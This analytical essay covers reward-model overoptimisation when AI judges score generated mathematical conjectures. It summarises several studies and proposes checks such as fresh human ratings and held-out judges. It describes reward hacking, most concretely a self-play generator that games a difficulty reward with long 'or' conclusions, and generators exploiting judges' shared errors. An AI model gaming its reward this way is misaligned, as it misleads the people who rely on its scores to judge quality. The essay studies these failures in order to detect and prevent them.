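How much a judge's favourite gains in quality depends on how closely the scores follow quality. Suppose both are normally distributed, measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let r be their correlation. If the two are jointly normal, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the score. Picking the top scorer of n candidates therefore raises the expected quality by r times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A perfect judge has r = 1 and gains the whole maximum.

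The table also gives the gain for r = 0.34, which is close to the best model's correlation (0.336) with people's average ratings of generated contest problems.

| Candidates | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.31 |

With 100 candidates, the average gain is 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. A perfect judge would gain 0.85 by choosing from only three candidates. The winner will be worse than the average candidate nearly one time in five. Its score will be about 2.51 standard deviations above average, so taking the score at face value overestimates the conjecture's quality by about 1.66 standard deviations on average.

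Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain from 0.85 to 1.31. Raising r from 0.34 to 0.52 would give the same gain with 100 candidates. Filtering gains less because it is less selective. With r = 0.34, keeping the top half of a batch raises average quality by 0.27 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth raises it by 0.60.

### Why the gain can vanish

In this model, more candidates always help a little if r is positive, but that conclusion depends on the judge's errors being normally distributed. If the raw score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and both are normal, a high score is divided between them in proportion to their variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With r = 0.34, about 12% of any excess in the score is quality (r² = 0.116) and the rest is error. The same division holds approximately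 if the errors stay within a narrow range.

The division no longer holds if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t². A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary conjecture, because a huge error is far more likely than exceptional quality. At a score of s, the expected quality is roughly 3/s standard deviations above average, which is 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100. The largest of 10,000 such errors is typically around 100, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would be barely better than one picked at random.

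A judge that rates from 0 to 9 can't be off by more than 9 points, but selection can still fail. Once several candidates have a 9, the program chooses among them at random, so the result depends on how many of those nines are mistakes.

Judges of conjectures could plausibly make rare, large errors. For example, a statement with two contradictory hypotheses is trivially true, because nothing satisfies both, but it can read like a sweeping theorem, and a judge that misses the contradiction may give it the highest rating. Small comparisons with experts are unlikely to reveal such errors. If one conjecture in a thousand badly misleads the judge, there was less than a 3% chance that the 27 expert ratings collected in the two studies of generated conjectures covered one.

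### Training changes the candidates

Keeping the best of n candidates does not change the generator, so misleading conjectures remain as rare as before. Training the generator makes them more common, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of the others. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealised version that multiplies each output's probability by e^(βs), where s is the output's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

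Suppose a judge mistakenly adds five points to the score of any conjecture with a certain feature, and one conjecture in a thousand has that feature before training. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the feature by e⁵, or about 148, so 13% of the output has it. With β = 2 the share is 96%, even though a reader might never have met the feature in the original batch.

Training also makes earlier tests of the judge less reliable. Researchers measure r on conjectures that a generator wrote before training, but the trained generator writes different ones. The correlation may be much lower on those, since training favours conjectures whose scores don't reflect their quality.

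### Experiments on overoptimisation

Most of the evidence on overoptimisation comes from chatbots. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Measuring how this affects the true quality of the answers requires many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

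They then optimised answers against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by keeping the best of up to 60,000 candidates. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Normally distributed errors alone would have made the gold score rise steadily, so either the errors were not normally distributed or some other process was at work.

For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for a given proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's usual ones. The KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000,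 which is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger generator did not overoptimise more. The models date from the GPT-3 era and the work is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found the same pattern.

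*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model and train a generator directly on people's preferences. It measured this by how often GPT-4 preferred the generators' answers. Longer answers often please judges, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

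The newest experiments measure how much additional preference data helps. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached by selecting from up to 8,192 candidates. This score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. Returns diminish steeply under either curve.

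If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), a million comparisons support only 41% more gain than a thousand. At ten minutes per comparison and 100 dollars an hour, a thousand specialist comparisons would cost about 17,000 dollars and a million about 17 million. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the amount of optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the relevant data. For best of n, this means n should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a generator, and nobody has repeated such experiments with a judge of mathematical interest.

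### Self-play with and without a guide

In the clearest case from conjecturing, the reward was at first for difficulty alone, with no rating of interest. The method was self-play, in which a generator writes problems and a solver tries them, so that each provides training material for the other. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a solver to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate level. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the generator wrote a simpler, related conjecture, and the solver attempted it eight times.

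The generator's reward was zero if all eight attempts failed or if the conjecture was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it was the share of attempts that failed, so the reward for a conjecture that the solver proved once in eight attempts was 7/8. This favours conjectures that are hard but provable, which sounds like a reasonable description of a good exercise.

The conjectures degenerated after about four million attempts by the model, when the generator began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its conjectures eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets'. Such a statement is easy to make true, because one true alternative is enough, but the solver has to find that alternative. This is probably why these statements earned such high rewards.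 Lean checked every proof, so all the conjectures that earned a reward were true.

Bailey and colleagues added a language model as a guide. It scored each conjecture from 0 to 5 for relevance to the target, then added up to two points for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant hypotheses. A conjecture whose conclusion had several unrelated alternatives scored zero overall. The program multiplied the guide's score, at most 8, by the reward for difficulty. With the guide, the length of the conjectures and the share with alternatives in the conclusion stayed close to those of the target theorems.

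The generator without the guide produced more conjectures that the solver could prove, but they were less useful for training the solver. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the cumulative share of target theorems proved, and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without. The standard error of these fits is about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is not decisive. Better evidence for the guide is that the version with it was ahead throughout the run.

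Two other comparisons show how much the generator's reward matters. In one, the generator received no target theorem and was prompted for "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorems. The reward still measured only difficulty, and the solver did no better than one trained without any conjectures. In the other, Bailey and colleagues didn't train the generator, so its conjectures could not degenerate, but the solver soon mastered most of them and ran out of new material.

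The guide's success has limits. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems, noted the flaws and added instructions to mark them down. The rubric mentions disjunctions because people had already seen them, and someone would have to notice a new kind of degenerate conjecture before the rubric could cover it. The rubric is also generous in places, giving 4 points out of 8 to a simple conjecture unrelated to the target.

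The guide's average score started high, because the generator's prompt already asked for useful lemmas, and stayed high. The rise in reward came mainly from difficulty. The experiment therefore shows that a guide can prevent a decline over 200 rounds, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a generator can gain a lot by raising the guide's score. Bailey and colleagues expect that a guide with fixed parameters won't be enough for the hardest problems.

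### Critics inside the loop

In the MECA system (Long, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), language models criticise a conjecture while other agents are still writing it. An explorer agent develops a statement along with partial arguments for or against it, called mechanisms. In one example, an argument shows that two similar optimisation steps land close together if both landing points stay inside a certain region. The system records the missing proof of that condition as a gap.

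One critic checks the arguments for a conjecture and another checks its statement. A further judge then sorts the conjectures. Those with too little support go back to the explorer, and those with an apparently complete proof or refutation leave the pipeline for separate checking. The system keeps a conjecture if the arguments establish a real part of it and leave one to three precise gaps. A last critic, which sees only the statement, tries to prove it or find a counterexample. Two more agents then attempt a proof and a refutation.

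Letting a system revise its ideas after criticism also gives bad ideas more chances to pass. In one of the experiments, the system could repair a rejected research direction up to four times, so each direction had up to five chances. A critic that wrongly passes a bad idea 10% of the time, independently at each attempt, would pass it within five attempts 41% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real critics' mistakes are not independent and a good revision removes the fault.

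As an outside check, Long and colleagues gave 100 finished conjectures to QED, a proof system built by another team. QED received only the statements and had five hours for each.

| Result | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Proved | 35 |
| Refuted | 11 |
| Unresolved, apparently because the proof is hard | 44 |
| Unresolved, with a missing assumption, an ambiguity or no starting point for a proof | 10 |

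The two verdicts differ most clearly on truth. The critics had accepted all 100 conjectures, but QED refuted 11 of them, even though they had survived at least two earlier searches for a counterexample. That is 24% of the 46 it settled, and some of the other 54 may also be false. Long and colleagues don't count refutations as failures. That is a fair way to judge the conjectures, but the critics still missed the counterexamples.

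The verdicts also differ on whether the conjectures were open and well stated. The system tries to keep only conjectures with an unresolved core, but a different program proved 35 of them within hours. The critics therefore overestimated how much was left to do, though a conjecture that is proved quickly isn't necessarily dull. Long and colleagues themselves judged why the other cases were unresolved, so the split between 44 hard conjectures and 10 flawed ones is partly a matter of opinion.

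The critics also assessed research value, but these assessments have no outside check. The paper's introduction announces a blinded assessment, but its experiments report no blinded ratings of the 100 conjectures. The system also judges novelty only against a fixed collection of sources, so a conjecture already proved in a paper outside the collection could pass as new.

A different experiment suggests that the critics' work on mechanisms helps. For each of 20 recent papers, the system received seven earlier papers and tried to reconstruct the new result. An evaluator compared its closest conjecture with the real theorem and gave an average score of 69.0 out of 100. A simpler program that drafted conjectures, then criticised and revised them five times, scored 48.0. The scores measure how well a system recovers results that people had already found worth publishing. The underlying models'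 training data may have included some of the 20 papers, though that would have helped both systems.

### An evolved measure of interest

A program can search for a formula that measures interest instead of asking a language model for a verdict. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FERMAT, a system that starts from a few definitions, such as zero, addition and divisibility, and combines them by fixed rules into new definitions and conjectures. A short program scores each new item for interest, and the system uses the scores to choose what to build on next.

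Language models wrote and revised these scoring programs over 64 rounds, and the search kept the best ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues judged the programs by how many of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book the system rediscovered in 60-second runs, with no human ratings during the search. The table gives the average number rediscovered from the arithmetic starting point.

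| How the system scored interest | Items rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.4 |
| Novelty, measured by a handwritten rule | 5.1 |
| Programs written by GPT-4o in one attempt (average of 64) | 6.5 |
| Simplicity of construction, by a handwritten rule | 8.6 |
| Evolved programs | 22.4 |
| Evolved programs that could reuse one another's parts | 24.0 |

The last two results come from only four runs each, and the standard deviation of the highest was 10.5, so they are effectively tied. Both are far ahead of the rest. GPT-4o's single attempts did poorly partly because they gave high scores to early, irrelevant items, which led the search further from the book. A person can also read an evolved program and see what it rewards, such as a balance between numbers that satisfy a definition and numbers that don't.

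Even so, the evolved programs, which had been optimised for one target, gave too much weight to equality. Equality is essential at the start, but the system later produced many redundant or empty statements about it. It also rediscovered few of the conjectures in the book. The target is a list of familiar results chosen for a textbook, so a search gets no credit for finding an interesting concept that the book omits. The method still relies on human judgment, but people exercised it earlier, when they compiled the list.

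### Fresh ratings and judges kept out of training

People can check for overoptimisation by rating samples of the generator's output at several stages of training. If the judge's score keeps rising while the human ratings level off or fall, the generator is probably exploiting the judge's errors. About 63 ratings at each of two stages would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of half a standard deviation. At the price assumed above, these 126 ratings would cost about 2,100 dollars, which is cheap compared with training.

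The ratings must cover the generator's newest conjectures, because older ratings cover conjectures that it no longer produces. Even then, the raters may overlook flaws, as the online raters did with the faulty contest problem. Specialists would do better, but they may share the model's bias toward familiar statements, and a sample of a few dozen rated conjectures will rarely include an error that affects one in a thousand.

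It is easier to keep a second model judge out of training and compare its scores with the first judge's. This works only if the judges make different mistakes, and Gangloff's two judges mostly made the same ones. A generator trained to score well with one of them might score well with the other by exploiting those shared mistakes. The second judge also loses its independence if developers use its scores to choose which training run to keep, because choosing the best of 20 runs is best-of-n selection applied to whole generators.

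Developers could instead train against several judges at once. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles of reward models can reduce overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 paper they cite, found that ensembles reduce it but don't eliminate it.

A generator may also learn to influence the judge by how it presents a conjecture. The remedy for style biases, rewriting every conjecture in the same plain format, leaves little room for this. It doesn't protect against a statement that is itself misleading.

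### Provers, counterexamples and novelty

Proof and counterexample searches are harder to exploit than a model's opinion, especially when Lean checks the result. They remove many false conjectures and identify which true ones are easy to prove. But they don't measure whether a conjecture is interesting. Lean accepted the long disjunctions, and a conjecture with contradictory hypotheses would also pass, since it has a valid proof.

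The search found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 54 of MECA's 100 conjectures, which left them open. It would be dangerous to reward a generator for conjectures that no prover can settle. Vague statements, missing hypotheses and needless complications all make a proof harder to find, so the generator could easily earn the reward without writing anything deep.

Checking novelty catches copies of known results, but a literature search can miss an earlier result stated in different words, and it accepts dull generalisations, most of which are new. Rewarding a program for producing something different from its earlier output does not replace judgment either. From all three starting points, FERMAT's handwritten novelty rule did about as well as random choice.

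### Judging by consequences

A program can also test whether a conjecture is useful. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for solutions to problems. It shows a model a proposed solution and measures how well the model then answers related questions with known answers, since a correct solution should contain a method that carries over to them. The test was tried on research-level problems, each with some correct and some incorrect solutions. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the solutions directly, it ranked a correct one above an incorrect one 71.4% of the time. Using the same model to run the test raised this to 79.6%. The test was also less sensitive to style and to authoritative-sounding claims.

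For conjectures, the equivalent would be to assume the statement and see what else a prover can then prove. But if the conjecture is false, the prover may be able to prove every test statement, true or not, because anything follows from a contradiction. A generator trained on this reward would learn to write false conjectures whose counterexamples are hard to find. Anyone using this test would need a strong search for counterexamples first, and the reward would still favour false statements that the search fails to refute.

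A more cautious version measures the effect on a solver that learns from a proof of the conjecture, so unproved statements get no reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests this idea on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. Its reward depends on whether training on a conjecture would change the solver in much the same direction as training on the verified proof of a related theorem. The paper compares this reward with others, including the guide's reward and a reward for difficulty alone, but each method was run only once, so small differences could be due to chance. The *CompassPlay* reward also favours conjectures that help with a fixed list of known problems, so it could give a low score to one that opens a new subject.
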